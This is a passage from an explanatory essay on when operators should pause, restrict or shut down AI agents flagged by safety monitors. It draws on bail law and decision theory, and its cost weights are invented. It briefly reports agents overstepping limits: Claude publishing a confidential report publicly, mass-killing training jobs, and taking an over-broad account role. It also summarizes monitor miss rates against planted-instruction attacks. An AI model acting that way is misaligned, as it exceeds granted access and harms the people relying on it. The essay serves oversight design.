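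The scale, which combines severity with reversibility, ranks harms but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. A 10 could easily be a thousand times as bad as a 7. To estimate the difference, an operator could use Stevenson and Mayson's method and ask the people affected how many wrongful halts they would accept to avoid one deletion of live data, raising or lowering the number until they found the choice difficult.

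How much a halt still prevents is largely a matter of timing. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Once the report was public, anyone could have copied it, so a later halt would have achieved little.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. A halt halfway through might have saved half of them. If the jobs had saved their progress, the rest of the loss would have been mostly time.
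- A user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude reached for a role with full control of the account. Granting the role does no damage until someone misuses it, so revoking it an hour later would probably have been enough.

A monitor that reads sessions only after they end, as OpenAI's internal one does, cannot prevent harm during a session, but it may still limit further harm.

The weights below are invented. They use one wrongful halt as the unit, so a harm with a weight of 40 is as bad as 40 wrongful halts.

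| Harm | When the flag arrives | Price of the harm | Share a halt still prevents | Value of a rightful halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live data deleted, backup exists | Before the command runs | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Live data deleted, backup exists | Halfway through | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Live data deleted, no backup | Before the command runs | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Confidential report published | Before publication | 400 | 100% | 400 |
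| Confidential report published | An hour afterwards | 400 | 5% | 20 |

The leak is ten times as bad as the recoverable deletion, but a halt an hour after the leak is worth no more than a halt halfway through the deletion. The threshold depends on the last column, because the more harm a halt would prevent, the lower the probability of danger needed to justify it.

The harm a missed attack would do also affects how an operator should read a monitor's miss rate. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks in which planted instructions tried to make the agent run hostile code, leak secrets or upload data. When they included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that the monitor allowed most of the additional missed attacks because it rated the harm as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. A miss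 rate that counts every case equally would give those misses the same weight as a leaked password.

Some harms may be too severe to measure with a survey. Stevenson and Mayson left murder, rape and domestic violence out of their study. They write that asking how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered is not meaningful, because almost everyone would accept a lifetime. The method could still cover such crimes if someone assumed how much worse they are than an assault. An operator would have to make a similar assumption about an agent that might break into another company's systems.

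A designer can instead forbid an action outright. Anthropic designed auto mode's monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who has a good reason to send them must run the command personally or leave auto mode, so even a ban gives some people a reason to switch the safeguard off.

An operator must also decide whom to ask how bad a wrongful halt is compared with a missed danger. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents imagined themselves as both prisoner and victim. The engineers who lose an afternoon to a wrongful halt may not be the people whose records a dangerous agent would delete, and an operator that surveys only the engineers will probably give too little weight to a missed danger.

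## Calculating the threshold

Once the company has measured both errors in the same unit, it can work out its halt threshold. Let p be the probability that a flagged agent is dangerous, F the cost of a wrongful halt and M the cost of a missed danger. In the simplest case, correct decisions cost nothing. Halting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the halt is wrongful only if the agent is safe, and letting the agent continue has an expected cost of p × M. Halting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

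p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a wrongful halt. The company doesn't have to put a dollar value on either error, because only the ratio between them matters. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the best decision unchanged.

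This formula counts no harm from halting an agent that was about to cause damage. That is reasonable if the agent's work had no value, for example because an attacker had taken over the whole task. More often, the agent has also done useful work that the halt disrupts, such as six hours of work before it tried to delete the wrong table. Wheeler's blog post *Setting the threshold for bail decisions* makes the same objection about jail. Analysts tend to count lost wages and lost jobs only for detainees who would have committed no crime, although the others lose their jobs too. Wheeler argues that this harm is real whether or not people think the detainees deserve it.

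The general formula therefore charges for the halt in every case. Let D be the cost of the halt, H the harm a dangerous agent would do, and e the share of that harm the halt prevents. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of p × H. Halting costs D plus whatever harm gets through anyway, which is p × (1 − e) × H. Halting is cheaper when

p × e × H > D, or p > D ÷ (e × H)

The product e × H is the value of a rightful halt before subtracting the loss the halt itself causes. With D = 1, the invented figures from the previous section give a threshold of 0.25% when the agent is about to publish a confidential report (e × H = 400) and 5% an hour after the report is published (e × H = 20).

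Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the equivalent rule for bail, in which the threshold is the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. A judge who thinks preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs would detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing one. Wheeler's example puts the cost of 90 days in jail at $4,700 and the cost of an average crime at $10,000. The threshold is then 47%, so a defendant with a 30% chance of committing a crime would be released. Counting lost wages would raise the threshold further.

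The rule can also produce thresholds that are impossible to meet. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, as Stevenson and Mayson's median respondent thought, jailing someone for a month requires certainty that they would otherwise commit a serious assault. For two months the threshold is 200%, so even certainty of a single assault is not enough.

The two formulas agree if M is the net loss from failing to halt a dangerous agent, e × H − D. Using e × H for M leaves out the harm done by the halt itself and makes the threshold too low. Elkan's example of this kind of mistake is a public dataset on German bank loans, whose cost table charges the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two entries should be equal, because the bank has the same money after refusing either customer. The mistake hardly matters when a halt does far less harm than it prevents.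 If a halt does 1 unit of harm and prevents 100, the simple formula gives 0.99% and the general one 1%. But if a month in jail does as much harm as the one assault it prevents, the simple formula gives 50% and the general one 100%.

Both formulas also assume that a 1% chance of losing 100 is no worse than a certain loss of 1. If a single deletion could bankrupt a company, that company would reasonably want a lower threshold.

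### Pausing or shutting down

For the invented company with 208 flags a day, suppose that destroying live data is as harmful as 100 pauses, so H = 100. A pause does 1 unit of harm and prevents 90% of H, since some flags arrive late. A shutdown prevents 95% of H but does 20 units of harm, because more work is lost or left half finished.

| | Cost (D) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Worth more than letting the agent continue above |
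|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 | 90% | 1 ÷ 90 = 1.1% |
| Shutdown | 20 | 95% | 20 ÷ 95 = 21% |

A flagged agent at this company has a 3.8% chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify a pause but far too low to justify a shutdown. Pausing all 208 flagged agents prevents 720 units of harm and causes a loss of 208 units, for a net gain of 512 a day. Shutting them all down prevents 760 units of harm but causes a loss of 4,160, for a net loss of 3,400 a day.

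So the company should pause agents on these flags even though 96% of them are wrong. But if pauses annoyed users enough to raise the actual harm per pause from 1 to 4, the threshold would rise to 4.4%, and pausing on every flag would do more harm than it prevented.

The 21% figure compares a shutdown with doing nothing. Compared with a pause, a shutdown prevents at most 5 more units of harm, even when the agent is certain to be dangerous, and causes 19 more. A pause is therefore better at every probability for as long as it can last. The company needs to consider a shutdown only when the pause has to end and it must either resume the task or abandon it. The 21% threshold then applies to the reviewer's latest estimate of the probability. If nobody has learned anything, the probability is still 3.8%, the agent should resume, and the pause has only postponed the harm. The assumed 90% therefore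 depends on someone using the pause to find out more.

Doctors have a similar option when they can test before treating. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the single treatment threshold in two. The doctor rules the disease out below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one. The company's lower threshold is 1.1%, and with these figures it has no higher threshold. If H were 1,000, a shutdown would prevent up to 50 more units than a pause, and shutting the agent down at once would be better above a probability of 38%.

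An operator can also run the calculation backwards to find the relative harms its current practice implies. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (Williams and Kolter, 2021) did this for 50 magistrates in two Pennsylvania counties. In its model, a magistrate sets cash bail when the drop in the chance of a missed court date, multiplied by the harm of missing it, outweighs the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. The paper then inferred from each magistrate's decisions how bad that magistrate considered a missed date, relative to jailing someone. By the same logic, a company that shuts down every agent on a 3.8% flag is acting as if a deletion were at least 547 times as bad as a pause, which its managers may not believe.

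### When the harm or the base rate is wrong by a factor of ten

H and the base rate are both hard to estimate, and either estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of ten. The table shows the best response to a flag if the company's monitor and halt costs stay the same. "Then shut down" means the company should end the task if the pause runs out before anyone has learned anything.

| Dangerous sessions a day | Chance that a flag is correct | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
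|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | Continue | Continue | Pause |
| 10 | 3.8% | Continue | Pause | Pause, then shut down |
| 100 | 29% | Pause | Pause, then shut down | Pause, then shut down |

The rule depends on the probability multiplied by the harm, so opposite errors roughly cancel. A company that overestimates H tenfold and underestimates the base rate tenfold will still choose correctly. Errors in the same direction compound, and can lead the company to shut down an agent over a flag that deserves no response.

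Smaller errors in the estimate often don't change the decision. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) notes that a small error in a probability can change a decision if it crosses the threshold, while a larger one that stays on the same side may have no effect. If the company estimated the chance that a flag is correct at anything from 1.2% to 20%, it would still pause the agent and let it resume if nothing turned up.

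Some bail decisions similarly depend little on the weights given to bad outcomes, such as a new crime, and to needless harshness. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) computed the best bail decision for a grid of possible weights. The lenient option was a signature bond, which requires no cash up front. It was best for the vast majority of cases unless a bad outcome was weighted much more heavily than needless harshness.

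An operator that can't narrow down its inputs has a good reason to pause. Pausing on a flag loses about 0.6 units on average if only one session a day is dangerous and H is 100, while failing to pause loses about 34 if ten sessions are dangerous and H is 1,000. This argument works for pauses because pausing by mistake loses so little, whereas a mistaken policy of shutting agents down could lose nearly 20 units per flag.

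### Choosing a point on the monitor's trade-off curve

The calculation so far assumes fixed flags, but many monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to count as a flag. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous agents but also stops more safe ones. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the monitor's ROC curve, which shows this trade-off.

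Suppose the company could run its monitor at three settings and would pause every flagged agent.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags a day | Precision | Daily gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 56 | 11% | 484 |
| Current | 80% | 2% | 208 | 3.8% | 512 |
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 509 | 1.8% | 301 |

The current setting is the best of the three. The loose setting's overall precision of 1.8% is above the 1.1% threshold only because the better flags raise the average. Of the 301 flags it adds to the current setting, only one is correct, a precision of 0.3%, so pausing on them loses money. The threshold has to apply to the weakest flags that the operator acts on.

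The same reasoning gives a formula for the best point on the curve. A slightly lower cut-off raises recall a little and the false-positive rate a little. The gain is the rise in recall × the base rate × M, and the loss is the rise in the false-positive rate × (1 − the base rate) × F. The operator should keep lowering the cut-off until the two are equal, which happens where

slope of the curve = (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate × F ÷ M

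For a pause, F is 1 and M is the net loss of 89, so at a base rate of one in 1,000 the slope is 999 ÷ 89, or about 11. Loosening the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least 11 points of recall. Moving from the strict threshold to the current one adds 13 points of recall for each point of false positives, and moving from the current one to the loose one adds about 3.

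A common shortcut is to choose the cut-off with the largest difference between recall and the false-positive rate, known as Youden's index. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index has a built-in cost ratio that changes with the base rate, even though using it requires neither costs nor a base rate. When a quarter of patients have a disease, the index gives one missed case the same weight as three false alarms. At the company's base rate, it would give one missed danger the same weight as 999 wrongful pauses. Using it would mean choosing the loose setting and losing 211 units a day.

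An operator comparing several monitors has the same problem. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. One small model, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless ones. If at most 5% of real content is harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, its errors do the least total damage of the six general-purpose models Hu compared. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, models that miss less become more attractive.

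Moving along the curve doesn't make a monitor better at telling dangerous sessions from safe ones. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a flag justifies a shutdown only if it is at least 266 times as common among dangerous sessions as among safe ones. The company's flag is 40 times as common, so with the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.3%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) does the same calculation for bail. If 3% of defendants would be rearrested for a violent felony, a high-risk label has to be 32 times as common among them as among other defendants to be right half the time. The paper estimates that existing tools reach a ratio of about 2 to 6.

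### Turning scores into probabilities

A monitor's score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of danger. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out to be dangerous. Thresholds of 1.1% or 21% are probabilities, so an operator can meaningfully compare them only with calibrated scores.

All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident. He corrected each one by dividing its log-odds by a single number, which pulls extreme probabilities towards 50%. He fitted that number on half of the items and checked it on the other half. The correction reduced the average calibration error 2.8 to 6 times. The best divisor ranged from 2.7 to 9, so a stated 99% became about 85% for one model and about 62% for another. These were fairly small open models judging posts and prompts, and a monitor for agents would need its own correction. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found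 that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard gave less reliable probabilities, even though they were two of the most accurate safety classifiers it tested.

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor gives wrong probabilities when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on test cases of which half are dangerous, and it gives a session a 90% chance of being dangerous. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting that probability to a different base rate. The operator converts the probability to odds, multiplies by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. At a new base rate of one in 1,000, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%, which is too low even for a pause. The formula assumes that dangerous sessions look the same in both populations and that safe sessions do too, which is doubtful if the developer made up the test cases.

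Calibration corrects a monitor's scores but doesn't make the monitor better at telling dangerous agents from safe ones. Pollanen proves that rescaling scores without reordering the cases doesn't change the trade-off curve. An operator with enough labelled cases could skip the conversion and look for the lowest score at which a flag is worth acting on. But it would have to repeat the search whenever it weighed mistaken halts against missed dangers differently, whereas a calibrated probability works with any threshold.

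### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

When the monitor is a language model, its instructions can state how bad each kind of error is and leave the decision to the model. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this approach on AI code reviewers, which accept or reject proposed changes to a program (patches). They collected 360 issues from public code projects, each with one patch that had passed its tests and one that had failed. Four reviewers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 in Codex) gave 15,792 responses. In the main comparison, the reviewers also saw a warning or an all-clear from a fifth model acting as a monitor.

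Each reviewer judged the same patch with the same evidence under two prompts. In the first, accepting a bad patch was as bad as rejecting a good one, and the reviewer was to reject a patch if its chance of failing was at least 50%. In the second, accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. The second prompt should change some decisions but none of the estimated probabilities, because the patch is the same.

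The probabilities moved anyway, by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points depending on the reviewer, and not always towards caution. In a controlled subset, three of the reviewers reported a lower risk of failure, on average, when a failure would be worse. Grok's average hardly changed because its rises and falls cancelled out. In 37 of 80 cases with an all-clear, Mistral gave the exact cut-off printed in the prompt as its estimate.

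Some of this movement is noise, since a reviewer can give different answers to the same prompt. Kudum and colleagues measured this noise and found that changing the costs moved the estimates by more than the noise for three reviewers, but the result for DeepSeek was unclear. As a check, they also lowered the stated failure rate from 50% to 10%, which should change the estimates, and all four reviewers lowered theirs.

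The decisions were poor. The table gives the average loss per issue with errors weighted 10:1. A reviewer that rejected every patch would have a loss of exactly 1 per issue, because it would turn down the one good patch.

| Reviewer | Reviewer decides, with the 10:1 costs in its prompt | Code applies the 9.1% threshold to the estimate from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 1.13 |
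| Grok | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than rejecting everything. GPT-5.5 did worst, although its estimates were the most accurate of the four when the prompt mentioned no costs. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 followed the rule in 88% to 98% of cases, making the decision that their own estimates and the stated threshold implied. Much of the loss came from the estimates themselves. The second column shows how much of the loss disappears when the estimates come from a prompt with equal costs.

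Kudum and colleagues' remedy splits the decision into three steps. The reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, a formula fitted on separate cases calibrates that estimate and combines it with the monitor's score, and ordinary code applies the threshold. With equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, on average about 0.07 less than the calibrated reviewers alone.

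*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) supports the same division of labour. Language models answered hard exam questions with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 100, and they declined to answer about as often whatever the penalty. Applying a rule afterwards to the confidence they reported would have avoided large losses. In Claude Code's auto mode, the wording of the instructions effectively sets the threshold. The mode gives operators no probability, so an operator that weighs errors differently cannot apply its own threshold.

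At 10:1 the split system accepted no patches, so it did no better than rejecting everything. Half the patches were bad by design, so to accept one, the system had to lower the chance of failure from 50% to below 9.1%. That takes evidence more than ten times as likely for a good patch as for a bad one, and its scores were never that strong. For an operator whose agents are dangerous one time in a thousand, the probability of danger starts low. If the monitor is too weak, no score will raise that probability above the threshold, and a correctly calculated rule will halt nothing.

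## Choosing the response and limiting how long it lasts

So far, the invented company could respond to a flag only by pausing the agent or shutting it down. Real operators can also take milder steps, such as refusing a single command or removing access to one database. Federal judges have a similar range of options between sending a defendant home and jailing them, and Congress gave them a rule for choosing.

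### The least restrictive conditions

Section 3142 of the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) requires a judge to start from release on the defendant's promise to return, or on a bond that requires no money up front. If that would endanger someone, or would not reasonably assure that the defendant comes back to court, the judge adds conditions and must choose the "least restrictive" combination that would be enough. The statute gives thirteen examples, including a curfew, regular reports to an agency and a ban on contacting the alleged victim, and allows any other condition that is reasonably necessary. The judge orders detention only after a hearing and if no combination of conditions would be enough.

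To detain a defendant as dangerous, the government must show by clear and convincing evidence that no condition of release, such as supervision or a curfew, would contain the danger. Proving that the defendant is dangerous isn't enough. An operator could adopt the same rule and require whoever proposes a shutdown to explain why a smaller restriction wouldn't work.

The statute also forbids any financial condition that results in detention, because judges used to jail people by setting bail they couldn't pay. An operator can similarly leave an agent running but effectively halt it by removing the tools its task requires. The operator should count all the harm from the lost work, as it would for any other halt.

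There are large exceptions. For some charges, including drug offences with a maximum sentence of ten years or more, the judge must presume that no release conditions are enough unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Congress in effect decided much of the question of whether to detain these defendants in advance, similar to how Anthropic designed auto mode's monitor never to approve sending secrets outside.

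### Five responses to a flag

| Response | What the agent can still do | Harm it may fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | Everything else | The same damage by another command |
| Narrow its permissions | Any work the remaining permissions allow | Damage through access the agent keeps |
| Move it to a sandbox | Work on copies of the real data | A leak, if the sandbox has internet access |
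| Pause it | Nothing until someone decides | Damage after it resumes |
| Shut it down | Nothing | Damage from half-finished work |

In Claude Code, an operator can sharply restrict an agent's permissions without stopping it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a mode in which the agent can read files but must ask before doing almost anything else, and another in which it can use only tools the operator approved beforehand. Users can switch modes during a session. In auto mode, the monitor can also allow access to particular internet addresses for a single command.

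The table's order is only a rough guide to how burdensome each response is. An agent that sends invoices can't do so in a sandbox, so moving it there stops its work as completely as pausing it would. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

The threshold formula extends to any two neighbouring responses. Let D₁ and e₁ be the cost of the milder one and the share of the harm it prevents, and D₂ and e₂ the same for the harsher one. The harsher response is better only if

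p × (e₂ − e₁) × H > D₂ − D₁

Suppose a reviewer thinks a flagged agent is 42% likely to destroy live data, which would do 100 units of harm. Shutting the agent down prevents 95% of that harm but does 20 units of harm itself. Taking away its permission to delete anything might prevent 80% and do only 4 units, because the agent can continue the rest of its task. The shutdown prevents at most 15 more units of harm than the restriction and does 16 more, so the restriction is better even if the reviewer is certain the agent will destroy the data. If losing the data would do 1,000 units of harm, a shutdown would be better at any probability above 11%.

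The statute and the formula can call for different responses. The statute sets a level of safety and requires the mildest measure that reaches it, while the formula allows some danger to remain when removing it would do more harm than it prevents. They call for the same response when one small restriction removes nearly all the danger. An operator with little confidence in its estimate of H may find the statute's rule easier to apply, because it can ask its engineers whether a restriction would contain the agent without first putting a value on a deletion.

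### How two products count refusals

Claude Code and Codex both start with the mildest response, refusing one action, and do more only when refusals pile up.

Auto mode pauses and asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and resumes once the user approves the pending action. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total count runs for the whole session. Operators can't change either limit.

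According to Anthropic's more recent documentation, the system no longer terminates the run at the limit when no user is present. It blocks the refused action and lets the agent keep working. An operator that wants unattended agents to stop after repeated refusals now has to arrange that separately.

A monitor's mistakes cluster, as Ji and colleagues found, so the limit of three refusals in a row will stop safe agents more often than it would if the mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a safe session with 500 checked actions would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching the limit. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the monitor lacks context about the user's infrastructure. If so, most sessions that reach the limit are safe, and asking the user is a much better response than a shutdown.

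A safe agent will reach the limit of twenty if its session is long enough. At the same false-positive rate, it will receive about twenty wrongful refusals over 5,000 checked actions.

Codex avoids this by counting refusals over a moving window. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the system interrupts the agent's current turn (the work it does in response to one message) after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Ten in fifty is a refusal rate of 20%, whereas the monitor in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues refused only about 1% of the actions it reviewed. At that rate, a longer turn would bring an agent hardly any closer to the limit of ten.

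After a refusal, Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and to continue only if it has a materially safer alternative. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

Both products limit what a user's override permits. In Codex, an approval covers one retry of the exact action the monitor blocked, and the monitor reviews the retry and may block it again. In auto mode, a user who wants to lift a block on a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, has to name the branch as well as the action. Telling the agent "you can force-push" isn't enough. The permission normally covers only that one action.

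### Time limits on detention

A pause that starts as a mild response can become a harsh one if it lasts long enough. Criminal procedure deals with this by requiring more evidence the longer someone is detained.

Police may arrest someone without a warrant if they have probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Because no judge has checked those grounds, the Constitution requires one to do so soon after the arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), a case from Florida, where police could hold people for thirty days or more without such a check. The Court required a "prompt" decision but set no deadline, and years of lawsuits followed over what counted as prompt.

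In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court set a 48-hour limit on how long a person arrested without a warrant can ordinarily be held before a judge decides whether there was probable cause. The California county had allowed two days but didn't count weekends and holidays, so a person could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. After 48 hours, the government must prove an emergency or another extraordinary circumstance, and a weekend doesn't qualify. Even a shorter delay is unlawful if the police use it to look for evidence to justify the arrest, or if they delay out of ill will or for no reason.

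This first check covers only the grounds for the arrest. In federal cases, the judge considers danger at the detention hearing, which must be held at the defendant's first appearance unless one side asks for more time. The government can normally get no more than three extra days and the defendant no more than five. The judge can reopen the hearing at any time before trial if new information has a material bearing on whether release conditions would be enough.

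The U.S. Code also allows a temporary hold for people who were already on bail, probation or parole, and for some noncitizens. The judge only has to find that the person "may flee or pose a danger", and the hold lasts at most ten days while the responsible authorities decide whether to take custody. If they don't, the ordinary bail rules apply.

| Hold | Usual limit | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
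| Arrest without a warrant, before a judge's check | 48 hours | The police officer's view that there is probable cause |
| Wait for a detention hearing | 3 or 5 working days | A request for more time in a case that qualifies for a hearing |
| Temporary hold for another authority | 10 working days | A finding that the person may flee or be dangerous |
| Detention until trial | Often months | Clear and convincing evidence that no conditions would keep others safe |

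The progression isn't perfectly regular, but the longest detention clearly requires the strongest evidence. The halt formula likewise requires stronger evidence for longer pauses of an agent. If a pause loses 1 unit of value an hour and would prevent 90 units of harm from a dangerous agent, an hour's pause requires a 1.1% chance of danger and a full day's pause requires 27%. A weak flag can therefore justify a short hold but not a long one. To justify keeping the agent paused, someone has to find evidence that raises the probability of danger before the losses from waiting exceed the harm the pause is expected to prevent.

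Operators should depart from *McLaughlin* in one respect. Police may not hold a person while they look for evidence to justify the arrest, but operators pause an agent precisely to look for evidence. The difference is reasonable because an arrest does serious harm as soon as it begins, while a short pause does so little harm that even a small chance of danger can justify it. Reviewers also seldom need to wait for more evidence, because most of it is already in the agent's log.

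### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require operators to have a way of stopping some AI systems, but it gives no rule for when to use it. Under the AI Act provision on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database would arguably not be in a safe state, so the requirement affects how an operator stops an agent as well as whether the operator can.

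The article requires oversight that is "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context, which somewhat resembles the American rule on conditions. But it doesn't specify a probability of harm, a standard of evidence or a limit on how long an interruption may last. It is more specific about biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

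Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in law enforcement or migration control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. Systems put on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly later. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so most operators of such agents will have to write their own rules for halting them.

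### Reviewing 208 flags a day

To finish its procedure, the invented company pauses every flagged agent, and a reviewer reads the session and either condemns or clears it. Suppose reviewers condemn 90% of the dangerous sessions and clear 95% of the safe ones, though real reviewers may be less accurate.

| | Condemned | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Safe | 10 | 190 | 200 |
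| Total | 17.2 | 190.8 | 208 |
| Share dangerous | 42% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

The flag alone justified only a pause. If the session is condemned, the probability that it is dangerous is 42%, above the 21% threshold for a shutdown, so the company shuts the agent down. If it is cleared, the probability is 0.4%, below the 1.1% threshold for a pause, so the agent resumes.

The monitor may flag a cleared agent again. If the second flag were independent of the first, it would raise the probability of danger from 0.4% to about 14%. But if the agent is repeating the conduct that the reviewer has just cleared, the second flag adds almost no information. Under the U.S. Code, a judge may reopen a hearing only if the party requesting it has information that it didn't have the first time. A reviewer should likewise look for what the agent has done since the last review.

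Review makes the pauses useful, but it also leads to shutdowns, which cause losses of their own. Each dangerous session would do 100 units of harm, and a pause comes in time to prevent 90 of them. Reviewers catch 7.2 of these sessions a day, which prevents 648 units of harm. The 17.2 shutdowns lose 344 units and the 208 pauses lose 208, leaving a net gain of 96 units a day. The earlier figure of 512 assumed that a pause was enough to end the danger. If reviewers could remove an agent's permission to delete instead of shutting it down, and this lost 4 units each time and prevented 80% of the harm, the net gain would be about 300 units a day.

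The threshold for pausing is higher when we count what happens after the pause. Pausing a dangerous session gains 62 units on average. Pausing a safe one loses 2 units, 1 from the pause itself and 1 from the one-in-twenty chance of a mistaken shutdown. Pausing for review is therefore worthwhile only if the flag has at least a 3.1% chance of being correct. The average flag has a 3.8% chance, so it only just qualifies.

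### When there are too few reviewers

At 15 minutes each, 208 reviews a day take 52 hours, which is the work of six and a half people on eight-hour shifts without a break, seven days a week. If the company has five reviewers, they can read 160 sessions a day, so the queue grows by 48 a day. After ten days, 480 paused agents are waiting, and the next one will wait three days. Even seven reviewers would fall behind on a busy day, or overnight if they all work in the daytime.

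The company needs to keep waits short. It gains about 1.5 units per flag from reviewing, before subtracting the harm from pauses, so the procedure does more harm than good once an average pause does more than 1.5 units of harm. If queues doubled the harm from a pause from 1 unit to 2, a flag would need a 4.7% chance of being correct to justify a pause, and the company should stop pausing agents on an average flag.

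A time limit on each halt would keep the queue from growing without end. If nobody had read an agent's session by the deadline, the agent would resume by default, since a 3.8% chance of danger is too low to justify a shutdown. The company would then release 48 unreviewed agents a day, about two of them dangerous. For a harm ten times as large, the default would be a shutdown instead, so the operator should set the default separately for each kind of harm.

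A monitor's failure to review an action is not evidence that the action is dangerous. OpenAI explains that Codex notifies the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. In auto mode, if a separate safety check prevents the monitor from judging an action, the action stays blocked, but the block doesn't count towards the limits of three and twenty.

Raising fewer flags works better than letting unreviewed pauses expire. At the monitor's strict setting, the company gets 56 flags a day, 6 of them correct, and two people can review them in 14 hours. The daily gain is 272 units, almost three times the gain at the current setting with a full staff. The current setting raises 152 more flags, but only two of those (1.3%) catch dangerous sessions, which is too few to justify pausing and reviewing them all. When the company counted only the pauses, the current setting looked slightly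 better than the strict one.

A shortage of reviewers doesn't justify making agents wait indefinitely, because the company decides how many reviewers to have. Justice Scalia, who thought even 48 hours too long, rejected a similar excuse in his dissent in *McLaughlin*. If California had only one magistrate and a decision took a year, he wrote, nobody would call it prompt. The state decides how many magistrates it has, so it can't use a shortage of them to justify an unlimited delay.

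The five reviewers could instead spend only eleven and a half minutes on each session, which would let them get through all 208 in a day. But if rushing meant they cleared only 90% of the safe sessions instead of 95%, they would shut down 20 safe agents a day instead of 10, and the daily gain of 96 units would become a loss of 104.

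## Choosing who decides: accuracy and incentives

The invented company's figures rest on two doubtful assumptions, that its reviewers apply the company's threshold and that they catch 90% of the dangerous sessions they read. A reviewer who expects blame for one kind of error may use a different threshold without admitting it, and a tired reviewer may miss most of the dangerous sessions. Bail researchers have studied how blame affects judges' decisions and how often judges improve on an algorithm when they depart from its advice.

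### How blame changes a judge's threshold

When a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, the case can make headlines and damage the judge's career. Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* observes that nobody writes a story about a released defendant who goes on to live an ordinary life. A judge who jails someone needlessly runs little risk, because a person in jail cannot show that release would have been safe. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the same asymmetry in lending. A bank sees which borrowers default but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

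The threshold formula shows what this does to decisions. Suppose a judge personally feels a share a of the harm that jail does and a share b of the harm that a crime does. Then

judge's private threshold = (a ÷ b) × society's threshold

In Wheeler's example, society's threshold is 47%. A judge who feels 5% of the harm from jail and 50% of the harm from crime has a private threshold of 4.7%. That judge would jail someone with a 10% chance of committing a crime, although jail would do nearly five times as much harm as it prevents. More accurate predictions wouldn't solve this problem, because the judge would still weigh only the harm they feel.

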